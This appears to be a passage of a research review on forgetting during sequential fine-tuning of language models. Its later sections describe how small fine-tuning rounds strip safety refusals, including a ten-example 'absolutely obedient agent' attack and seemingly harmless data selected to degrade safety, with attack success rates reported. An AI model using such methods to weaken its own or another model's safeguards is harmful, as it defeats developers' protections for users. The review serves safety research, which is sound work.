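Trying every order is practical only for short sequences. Three rounds have six possible orders, four have 24, and eight have 40,320. Even six can be too many. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes running only two of the six orders of three mental health and emotion tasks on an 8B model, because the rest would have taken too much computing time. *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning* (2025) defines the problem as finding the order with the highest average accuracy, and notes that a brute-force search has to compare every permutation.

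In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), Bell and Lawrence found that image classification models did significantly better when neighbouring tasks were as different as possible than when tasks were in random order or similar tasks were neighbours. They had started from the hypothesis that similar tasks should be neighbours, so that the model never has to change abruptly.

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, offer a theory of why this might happen. They analyse a linear network that learns one task after another, each to completion, and derive its average total error at the end:

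$$\bar{\epsilon} = \left\lVert (C^{\text{out}})^{1/2}\left(I - (I + C^{\text{in},U})^{-1} C^{\text{in}}\right)\right\rVert_F^2$$

The matrix $C^{\text{in}}$ contains the similarity between the inputs of each pair of tasks, $C^{\text{out}}$ does the same for the correct outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $C^{\text{in},U}$ keeps only the entries of $C^{\text{in}}$ above the diagonal and sets the rest to zero. Reordering the tasks changes which entries are above the diagonal, so the error depends on the order.

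Suppose three tasks have fully correlated outputs. Two have an input similarity of 0.6 to each other, and the third is an outlier with a similarity of 0.2 to each. The total error before training is 3. The formula gives a final error of 0.087 if the outlier comes first, 0.095 if second and 0.168 if last. The network performs perfectly on the task it learned last, so all the remaining error comes from the two earlier tasks, and a final round on a typical task disturbs those less than the outlier would.

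Li and Hiratani draw two rules from the theory. Training should start with the least typical task and end with the most typical, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. Both rules improved accuracy in small image classifiers. Nobody seems to have tested them on rounds of language model fine-tuning, where the network is nonlinear and already trained at the start.

The most direct attempt with language models, *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (Tang, Yuen and colleagues, 2026), partly follows the opposite principle. Its automatic procedure divides eight tasks into two groups of four, gives each group its own LoRA weights, and then picks an order within each group. It uses the tasks' gradients and features such as answer length and format to measure how different two tasks are. When scoring an order, it penalises large differences between neighbouring tasks and a final task that is likely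 to interfere with earlier ones, and it rewards putting complex tasks early.

With the groups fixed, Tang and colleagues compared the chosen order with two random ones on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Order within the group | Average score, group 1 | Average score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, first | 54.9 | 25.9 |
| Random, second | 54.0 | 27.8 |
| Automatic | 55.8 | 33.9 |

The automatic order beat the two others in both groups, by one or two points in the first and by six to eight in the second. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each group has 24 possible orders and one picked at random would beat two others in both groups about one time in nine. Compared with groups and orders that the researchers had designed by hand, the full procedure was only 0.3 points better on this model and 1.7 points better on another. The score also combines the smoothness penalty with five other terms,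 so the result doesn't show that smooth transitions help language models. *GRID* (2025) gives some independent support for putting complex tasks early. It reports less forgetting when harder tasks come first, but it used prompt tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt for the model without changing its weights.

These methods choose an order by its effect on task performance, but an order that is good for the tasks could still be bad for safety. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs without replay, the models lost an average of about two points or less on earlier tasks, so their task scores gave little reason to prefer one order over another. But the final ASR on Llama was more than twice as high in the worst order as in the best.

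## Whether lost behaviour is erased or only hidden

A low score after a later round can't show whether a behaviour is gone from the weights or only inaccessible, so researchers try to bring it back and measure how much help that takes.

The easiest way to check whether a lost behaviour is only hidden is to change the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if the model answers a reworded question correctly, it probably kept the ability. But if the new prompt contains worked examples, they may supply some of the missing information. A wrong answer shows only that that particular prompt did not work.

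A model cannot relearn old material from unrelated data. If its score on an earlier test rises after training on such data, that is good evidence that the knowledge survived, unless the new data taught a skill that test also requires, such as giving short answers.

Recovery after training on a few old examples is harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the behaviour afresh. It is stronger evidence that the behaviour was only hidden if the examples don't contain the answers to the test questions, or if a model that never went through the earlier round of training gains less from the same examples.

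Researchers can also undo part of the weight change from the later round. Undoing all of it restores the old model, so it can't show whether the behaviour was erased or hidden. The test suggests the behaviour was only hidden if undoing a small part brings it back, the model keeps much of what it learned in the new round, and undoing a random part of the same size has no effect.

### When a prompt triggers the wrong skill

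A prompt rarely specifies a task completely, so a model has to infer what kind of answer to give. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the new data, so a different prompt may bring back a skill that seemed lost.

Jiang and colleagues use a formula that separates the two parts. In adapted notation it is

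$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z \mid x)\, dz$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $z$ the task the model infers. Suppose a model picks the right task 90% of the time, then answers correctly in 80% of cases, and always fails on the wrong task. It scores 72%. If a later round lowers the chance of picking the right task to 30%, the score drops to 24%, although the skill itself has not changed.

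To test this idea, they represented each task by a "function vector" computed from the model's internal activity. They gave the model worked examples with shuffled answers, which usually makes it fail. Then, for one attention head at a time (a component that moves information between positions in a text), they replaced the head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get the function vector.

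One study fine-tuned chat models on several tasks in sequence, then tested them on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a text. Adding the original model's HellaSwag vector to the hidden states raised the score by an average of 7.3 points in one set of runs. In another case, subtracting the vector of the newly trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Part of the ability was evidently still in the weights. But the gains from adding the vector are for the best of five layers, which makes the method look more effective than it is, and some of the ability that wasn't recovered may have been overwritten.

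In an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) separate knowledge from instruction following more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in sequence and presented each test question both as a text to continue and as an instruction to choose among options. By the end, accuracy had risen by 1.9 points on the texts and fallen by 10.2 points on the instructions. The model had retained the knowledge but become worse at giving answers in the requested form.

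Worked examples lowered the instruction scores by an average of 14.7 points compared with a plain prompt, whereas Harmon and colleagues had found that they partly restored instruction following in models specialised for code. The effect was even larger in the function-vector experiments. After a sequence of classification tasks, the same Llama model lost 10.5 points on HellaSwag with a plain prompt and 34.7 with five worked examples, which left it at about the level of guessing. Adding or subtracting a vector could recover some of the ability in such models, so a failed prompt is poor evidence that a skill is gone.

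### Facts about invented people

Facts are well suited to this question because one person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it again on questions in the same format about 20,000 new people.

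Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the new round's 62,500 updates. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. After this retraining, accuracy was close to 100% for the copy taken after 150 updates and 96% for the copy taken at the end of the round. They scored these answers more strictly than the earlier ones, requiring the whole answer to match and not just its first token.

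There is strong evidence that the facts survived the later training. "Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" calls a drop in performance spurious forgetting when the underlying knowledge remains, and attributes it to a decline in "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task.

But the model had learned the facts in pretraining. The first round of fine-tuning taught it only how to answer questions about them, and it lost that ability in the later round. Half of the original questions were probably enough to teach the ability again, so the recovery doesn't show that what the first round taught had survived. Zheng and colleagues' analysis of the weights even suggests that it hadn't. The later round's first 150 updates changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the first round had, while the gradients of the two tasks pointed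 in opposite directions. They conclude that these updates undid the earlier alignment. If so, the later round hid the knowledge by partly reversing the training that had made it accessible.

### Ten refusals and a rebound from zero

Zheng and colleagues also tried to restore refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They first repeated the "absolutely obedient agent" attack of Qi and colleagues, which fine-tunes a model on ten harmless examples. The share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 0% to 99.8%. They then trained it on ten other requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and the share fell to 0.8%.

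It seems unlikely that ten repair examples could replace everything the original safety training taught. But the attack consisted of only ten updates, so much of that training may have been intact, which makes this an easier case than a long round on code or math. The test also contained only harmful requests, so it could not detect over-refusal. One of the ten requests in the repair data asked how to *legally* evict a tenant, and the response refused to explain how to do it illegally. Training on refusals like that could easily teach a model to refuse too much.

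Training on unrelated tasks produced a more surprising recovery. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks of TRACE, the benchmark that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used for their three tasks. The table shows how test scores changed on three of the eight: judging the stance of Chinese social media posts, judging the stance of statements about monetary policy, and answering science questions.

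| Point in the sequence | Chinese posts | Monetary policy | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the task's own round | 56.6% | 71.3% | 59.3% |
| After the science round | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| After the arithmetic round that followed | 41.8% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| After all eight rounds | 45.9% | 56.4% | 23.9% |

A model that guessed among a few possible stances would score well above zero, so the science round had presumably made the model answer in a form that the grading did not accept. An arithmetic round could hardly have taught it to judge monetary policy, so that ability must have survived the science round. But the science score fell by more than half after the arithmetic round and never recovered. The model's science ability may also have survived in some form, but there is no sign of it in this experiment.

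### Freezing the bottom layers

If a new round mainly disturbs how a model applies its knowledge, developers might be able to protect the weights responsible for applying it. Zheng and colleagues found that the changes in internal activity began in the bottom layers, which process the input first, and grew towards the top. They therefore kept the bottom layers fixed during the new round. The table shows the results on the invented people.

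| Method | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing eight layers | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Freezing seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing was the best of the methods that used no old data, but a small part of its improvement from 11% to 44% came from stopping training once accuracy on the new people passed 99%. More than half of the original accuracy was still missing. Subtracting early weight changes worked poorly even though the recovery test had shown that nearly all the facts were still there, so a failed attempt to undo a round doesn't prove that the earlier behaviour was erased.

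They support the method with a bound for a simplified linear network with $L$ layers:

$$\lVert \tilde X^L - X^L \rVert \le L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\lVert X^0 \rVert$$

The left side is how far the round moves the network's final output. $X^0$ is the input, $\epsilon$ limits the change to each layer's weights, and $\delta$ limits the size of those weights. With 12 layers, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the output can move by at most about 21% of the size of the input. If only four layers can change, the limit is about 7%. That limit would be the same whichever eight layers were frozen, so the argument for freezing the bottom eight depends on the measurements.

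In models trained on real data, the benefit of freezing layers depended on the task. Freezing one layer after the first TRACE round prevented the collapse to zero, and the two stance tasks scored 49% and 54% after the science round. The science score still ended at 25%. In a model taught new facts over ten successive rounds, freezing one layer after the first round raised average accuracy from 62% to 71%. Freezing three layers from the start instead lowered it to 54%, apparently because the model needed those layers to learn the new material.

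A round of math training at a low learning rate reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score on general tests from 66.9 to 64.2. With one layer frozen, the average was 66.1 and math performance was about the same. A similar round on code raised the general average even without freezing, so there was no loss to prevent.

### Recall that returns by itself

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) describes forgotten facts that returned without any old data, special prompt or repair. The researchers pretrained a small language model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they split the possible answers into two lists, one for A and one for B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's list.

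The model's recall of B barely fell, but its recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as the model learned them, and then declined slowly for the rest of training. When the new people had answers from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start, with no collapse.

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler network that maps a key (whom and what the question is about) to an answer. The key for fact $i$ is

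$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. A question about anybody's home town, for instance, has the same wording apart from the name. The network turns each key into a hidden state $h_i$, an internal vector from which it reads the answer.

**The collapse.** All the new answers are on B's list, so early in training the updates have a common effect, which is to make answers from that list more likely. Because the old keys also contain $\mu$, the hidden states of the old facts move as well. For an old fact $a$,

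$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their hidden states. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $a$, so all the old hidden states shift together. Answers from B's list now beat the correct answers for A, but the differences between the facts in A remain. Even at the lowest point, the simple network still ranked the correct answer first among those on A's list for most of these facts.

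The recovery depends on the network's normalisation layer, which rescales every hidden state to a fixed length, as in modern language models. If the part that identifies a fact has length 1 and the common shift, at right angles to it, has length 3, rescaling the total to 1 shortens the identifying part to 0.32. If the shift shrinks to 0.5, the identifying part is 0.89 long after rescaling. A large shift helps with the new facts at first, because their identifying parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, and further training on the new facts reduces it.

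An equation for the length $s$ of the shift shows when it turns around:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}}\right)}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ is the length of the identifying part. $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the identifying parts. At first $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, so the shift grows. $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon falls close to zero, because the shared direction can favour B's list but can't distinguish between the answers on it. When $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive, the shift starts to shrink. Without normalisation the $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ term disappears, and in experiments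 without it, recall of A never recovered.

Training on each new fact also moves the model's answers for old facts with similar keys slightly towards the new fact's answer. These changes differ from fact to fact, so reversing the common shift doesn't cancel them. This erosion accumulates throughout the round, and it is the part of the forgetting that continued training makes permanent.

The small language model behaved as this theory predicts. When, for each attribute, Palit and colleagues removed the average change in the model's output scores across the facts in A about that attribute, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. Changing the learning rate or batch size changed the number of updates needed to reach the lowest point by a factor of three, but the model's accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed almost the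 same. The recovery therefore depends on learning the new facts rather than on the amount of training.

### One direction in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then tested how well OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on real text, recalled 422 facts it already knew. They fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new facts. The first kind was about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages. The second was about real products whose makers the model did not know.

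Recall of the old facts dropped with both invented people and real products, but recovered only with invented people. With real products, it kept declining even after the model had learned all the new facts. The researchers argue that the kind of product hints at its maker (a car model suggests a carmaker), so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the result comes from only one model.

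They also tried to undo the shift directly. For every weight matrix in the main layers, they calculated the change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its largest component, the single direction that accounts for the most change. This restored most of the lost recall after both kinds of training. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also made the model forget some of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on new facts.

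This is the strongest evidence here that a round of fine-tuning can hide knowledge without erasing it, because the edit used no old examples and a random edit failed. A third party could try the edit on a downloaded model if the weights from before the round are also available. It is more selective than the weight averaging that Harmon and colleagues tested, which shrinks every part of the change equally. Nobody seems to have tested the edit on skills such as math or on refusals.

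### How long hidden knowledge lasts

Hidden knowledge may not last through a long round of fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) pretrained small models on all the rules of an artificial grammar in which several rules can expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules.

The models soon stopped producing text with the missing rules. But if such text appeared in the prompt, they could still interpret it and predict what came next. This ability lasted orders of magnitude more updates before it also declined.

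At learning rate $\eta$, a model stopped using a rule after a number of updates proportional to $1/\eta$, but lost its internal representation of the rule after a number proportional to $1/\eta^2$. With a learning rate ten times lower, the behaviour takes ten times as many updates to disappear and the representation a hundred times as many. Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation between batches, which mostly cancels out and so moves the weights much more slowly than a persistent gradient that pushes them the same way at every step. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of the representation.

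A small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone showed a similar pattern. It stopped writing French long before update 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only around that update. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. A brief repair that works after a short round of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the same repair would work after a long one.

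Palit and colleagues explain the slow loss differently, attributing it to interference from particular new facts. Both mechanisms could operate at once. In both studies, outputs changed much faster than the knowledge behind them, so behaviour lost in a sudden drop early in a round is more likely to be recoverable than behaviour lost in a slow decline late in it.

### Retention or fast relearning?

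Ung and colleagues also tried to repair the safety losses that their task rounds had caused. In a third round, they trained the models on a random 5% of the original safety data. Safety accuracy returned nearly to where it had been after the first round, but task accuracy fell, least on the science questions of ARC and most on CommonsenseQA 2.0.

For ToxiGen and BBQ, 5% of the data is about 112 examples. The third round still lasted 100 updates of 128 examples each, as long as the other repair rounds, so the model trained on each example more than 100 times. In a separate test with all the safety data, five updates were enough for most of the recovery. That is far less training, but it could still have included more than 600 different examples.

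Neither result shows whether the model had retained its earlier training. Testing that would require a model that had the task round but not the first safety round, trained on the same 112 examples. If it did just as well, the third round would have quickly taught the behaviour from scratch. Dong and colleagues ran a control of this kind for math, and the reminder examples helped more after an earlier math round than without one.

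Fast relearning is a serious possibility for BBQ. The base model reached 84% accuracy after one round of training on the full BBQ data at a tenth of the usual learning rate. The model probably had to relearn mainly when to choose the "can't answer" option, and 112 examples may well be enough for that. On SaFeRDialogues, safety scores after the third round exceeded their original level, so the extra training must have taught the model something new as well.

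### From facts to refusals and coding style

The best-controlled experiments all concern facts or grammar. A model can't deduce one person's birthday from another's, so researchers can retrain it on some of the old facts and be confident that correct answers about the rest come from memory. But refusal is a general behaviour, and a few examples can teach it across all kinds of requests. The ten refusals that Zheng and colleagues used may have reactivated the original safety training, or they may have been enough to teach refusal to a model that had never had any. The same two explanations are possible for the ten-example repair by Xie and colleagues.

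The common shift could still explain why ordinary task training weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that helpful answers teach a model to comply with everything. If so, that tendency would remain useful throughout a code or math round, like the shift with the real products, and refusals would not return on their own. A small correction might restore them, which fits the ten-example repairs. But this explanation is inferred from how models recall facts. To test it, researchers would need to remove the largest component of the weight change after a code round, then measure both attack success rate and over-refusal.

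The evidence on coding style is slightly more direct. Luo, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5-Coder models (0.5B and 1.5B parameters) on code with one style of indentation or string formatting. They tested whether the output again changed quickly while the underlying representation faded slowly, and found this only in limited cases. A model that has switched to a new coding style may therefore still represent the old one, but the evidence is too weak for a developer to rely on this.

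## Why some rounds do more damage than others

After a round of fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, Ung and colleagues' model scored 47 points lower on BBQ but less than one point lower on SaFeRDialogues. Researchers explain such differences in two main ways. Some measure how far the later round moved the weights and how sensitive the earlier behaviour was to that move. Others measure how much the later round changed the model's responses.

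### Sharp and flat minima

Suppose round A ends at weights $\theta_A$ and round B then changes them by $\Delta$. The effect on the loss of round A is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A + \Delta) - \mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A) \approx \langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A), \Delta \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the old loss and describes how quickly its slope changes in each direction. If round A ended near a minimum, the slope there is close to zero and the first term disappears. The second term is largest when the whole change points in the most sharply curved direction, so

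$$\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A + \Delta) - \mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A) \lesssim \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

where $\rho$ is the largest curvature (the largest eigenvalue of $H$) and $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of the weight change.

In an invented example, two earlier tasks have loss curvatures of 200 and 20, and a later round moves the weights by 0.1. The loss can rise by up to ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1.0 on the first task and 0.1 on the second. If the answer is a single token, rises of that size cut the probability of the correct answer to about 37% and 90% of its earlier value, respectively.

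Ung and colleagues estimated $\rho$ after the first round for each of their six tasks, using 50 training examples per task. Training on two of the three safety tasks, BBQ and ToxiGen, ended in much sharper minima than training on the science and commonsense tasks. Training on the third, SaFeRDialogues, did not, and the model forgot little of it. Across the six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting.

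That fit is only moderate evidence, because it has six points and two of them are far from the rest. But curvature may explain why the model forgot BBQ after a round of ARC and didn't forget ARC after a round of BBQ, an asymmetry that answer formats can't explain.

Curvature alone can't explain why some rounds do more damage. The three rounds that followed BBQ all started from the same weights, with the same $\rho$, but caused losses of between 14 and 47 points, so the size or direction of the weight change must have differed.

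The bound also predicts that smaller weight changes do less damage. Ung and colleagues found that a higher learning rate in the second round caused more forgetting. The effect of the first round's learning rate was unclear. A higher first-round rate reduced later forgetting of BBQ and SaFeRDialogues, possibly by leading to flatter minima, but increased forgetting of ToxiGen.

A very low learning rate, however, can keep the model from learning the new task well enough. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting but left the model short of its target on the new task, even after more passes over the data.

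### Why the bound fails for large changes

The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same as it was at the starting point. If the weights in the first invented task moved by 1 instead of 0.1, the bound would allow the loss to rise by 100. A model that guesses among four options has a loss of only 1.4, so a bound that large is no use for estimating how much the model has forgotten.

The estimated maximum rise in the old loss can also be too low. The weights may enter a region where the old loss curves more sharply than it did at the start, and the loss can then rise by more than the estimate. The same can happen if round A stopped before reaching a minimum, because the slope term is then not zero. Ung and colleagues checked for this by inspecting the training losses and the size of the gradient updates. A third party who downloads a model usually can't do the same for its original safety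 training.

Over long training runs, the size of the change alone is a poor guide, as the three models that Harmon and colleagues compared showed.

### Directions that matter for safety

The direction of a weight change matters because most directions in a large model hardly affect any one behaviour. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the decline in safety as $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the weight change and the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's response probabilities on safety prompts react to a change in each direction. For a model that already gives the ideal responses, $F$ equals the Hessian of the safety loss.

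Research has found that a few directions in weight space account for most of the sensitivity of a model's earlier behaviour to weight changes. If a model has a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, a random change has only about one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions. If training on math changed the weights randomly, it should be almost harmless, so the damage it often does needs another explanation.

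Their answer is that the path of training bends. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, and $\nabla g$ the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have changed by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

Even if the gradient $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $(\nabla g)g$ may have one, which would bend the training path into them. Springer and colleagues use the term "alignment instability condition" for the case where there are a few sharp directions, the gradient initially avoids them, and the path then bends into them.

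A model with two weights shows how damage to safety can start slowly and then accelerate. The weight $h$ has no effect on the safety loss, which is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 200\, s^2$, where $s$ is the other weight. The new task's loss is $-h - hs$. Both weights start at zero, where training pushes only on $h$. As $h$ grows, increasing $s$ also lowers the task loss, so $s$ grows roughly as $t^2/2$, where $t$ is training time. The safety loss therefore grows as the fourth power of $t$, from 0.0025 at $t = 0.1$ to 0.64 at $t = 0.4$, and someone who measured it only during the first few steps would see almost no damage.

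Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power law for the general case and conclude that safety loss is inevitable when their condition holds. The derivation is less secure than the example because it allows for an error proportional to the cube of the total weight change, which could be larger than the fourth-power term early in training. They also didn't measure how strongly the path bends in a real model, because it would take too much computation.

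They tested whether weight changes in sensitive directions accompany a loss of safety. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, essentially $\Delta^\top F \Delta$, for each fine-tuned model. Another model graded the responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average grades after full fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Qwen | Llama |
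|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 random math problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 random general instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resemble those of harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

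The overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful examples than for the random and summary data, but a developer could have spotted the bad advice and harmful examples by reading them. The score would be most useful for the selected Alpaca examples, which look harmless but do great damage, and it did not stand out for them. Computing it also requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training.

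With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Llama's grade was 1.10 after LoRA training on two of the harmless datasets, no worse than before, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe.

### Selecting gentler data

In one experiment, leaving out the examples that conflicted most with safety reduced the damage from fine-tuning but did not prevent it, which suggests that conflicting gradients are not the main problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 256 extra safety examples had brought its attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the ASR to 83%. The 100 examples that conflicted least still raised it to 54%, and those chosen by another selection method raised it to 62%.

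This supports the view that checking gradients only at the start isn't enough. It isn't evidence against methods that repeat the check at every update, such as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's.

The fine-tuning was also harsher than an ordinary round. In the main experiment with the same model, 100 random examples lowered its MMLU score from 66% to 52%, and 5,000 lowered it to 31%, not far above guessing. LoRA, which had preserved reasoning during safety training, preserved safety here only when there was little data. The attack success rate was 25% after 100 examples and 59% after 5,000.

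Guo and colleagues also report evidence against the idea that safety is fragile because safety training ends in a sharp minimum. After additional safety training, the curvature for refusals fell by a factor of about 100 in most layers, but the model was still easy to break. After training on 100 harmless examples, the curvature in part of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They argue that this local sharpening makes refusals fragile.

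The sharpening could be an effect of losing the refusals rather than the cause. The curvature measure uses the gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain to refuse. Safety training would therefore lower the measure, and losing the refusals would raise it again, even if curvature had no effect on refusals.

### The first words of a refusal

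Qi and others proposed in 2024 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A refusal usually opens with words like "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and after that opening, ordinary next-token prediction tends to continue the refusal. If so, a round of training on code or math could shift these few token choices, and with them the model's safety, without changing much else, because the responses in that data begin by helping.

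Guo and colleagues' results are largely consistent with this. They converted each layer's activity at the start of the response into token scores. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and further. The tendency to refuse apparently remained, but the tendency to comply outweighed it.

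Forcing each response to begin with a refusal phrase reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 35% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 60% to 2% in a version with about 10,000. The early-token account predicts such a drop, but even a model with no safety training may continue an apology with a refusal. The phrase might also make the model refuse harmless requests.

In a third experiment, copying the last layer's activity at the first token from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because that activity determines almost everything about the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was.

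### Copying another author

The other main explanation starts from the fact that a question usually has many acceptable answers. SFT teaches the model the particular answers in the dataset, which often come from another model. Reinforcement learning (RL) samples answers from the model itself and makes the successful ones more probable. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

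where $\pi$ is the current model and $A(x,y)$ is high for good responses and low or negative for bad ones. In SFT, $y$ comes from the dataset and every response has the same weight.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure how far a round has moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

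averaged over prompts from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the model before the round. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and large if the new model rarely gives answers that the old one gave often. An invented example with the question "Is 7 a prime number?" shows how two equally accurate models can differ:

| Response | Before the round | After reinforcing its own correct answers | After copying another author |
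|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% | 66% | 1% |
| "Correct" | 30% | 33% | 98% |
| "No" | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the starting model | 0 | 0.14 | 2.33 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the one that copied another author's answers has a KL divergence 16 times as large. Reinforcing correct answers keeps "Yes" twice as likely as "Correct". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong answers and keeping the relative proportions of the rest gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model in KL. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, RL converges to the closest solution, though neural networks don't satisfy all the assumptions.

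### How well KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using both SFT and RL with many settings for each. The SFT answers for math and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The RL runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The team measured forgetting with six tests of general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and code.

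When RL and SFT reached the same performance on the new task, RL left the model's other abilities almost unchanged, while SFT caused substantial losses, which were worst after training on math. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 3B, 7B and 14B parameters. A curve based on KL divergence alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language model runs.

For a more thorough test, they used a small image network that had learned to classify digits and clothing, and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Here they could compare KL with other possible predictors:

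| Predictor | Variation in forgetting it accounts for |
|---|---|
| KL on the new task | 96% |
| KL with the old and new models swapped | 93% |
| Weight change, weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix | 58% |
| Largest stretch in the weight change (spectral norm) | 58% |
| Change in internal activity (squared distance) | 55% |
| Total weight change (sum of absolute values) | 34% |

SFT on correct labels calculated to move the network least in KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. In this setting, RL's advantage came from the answers it led the network to, and SFT could have the same advantage with the right data.

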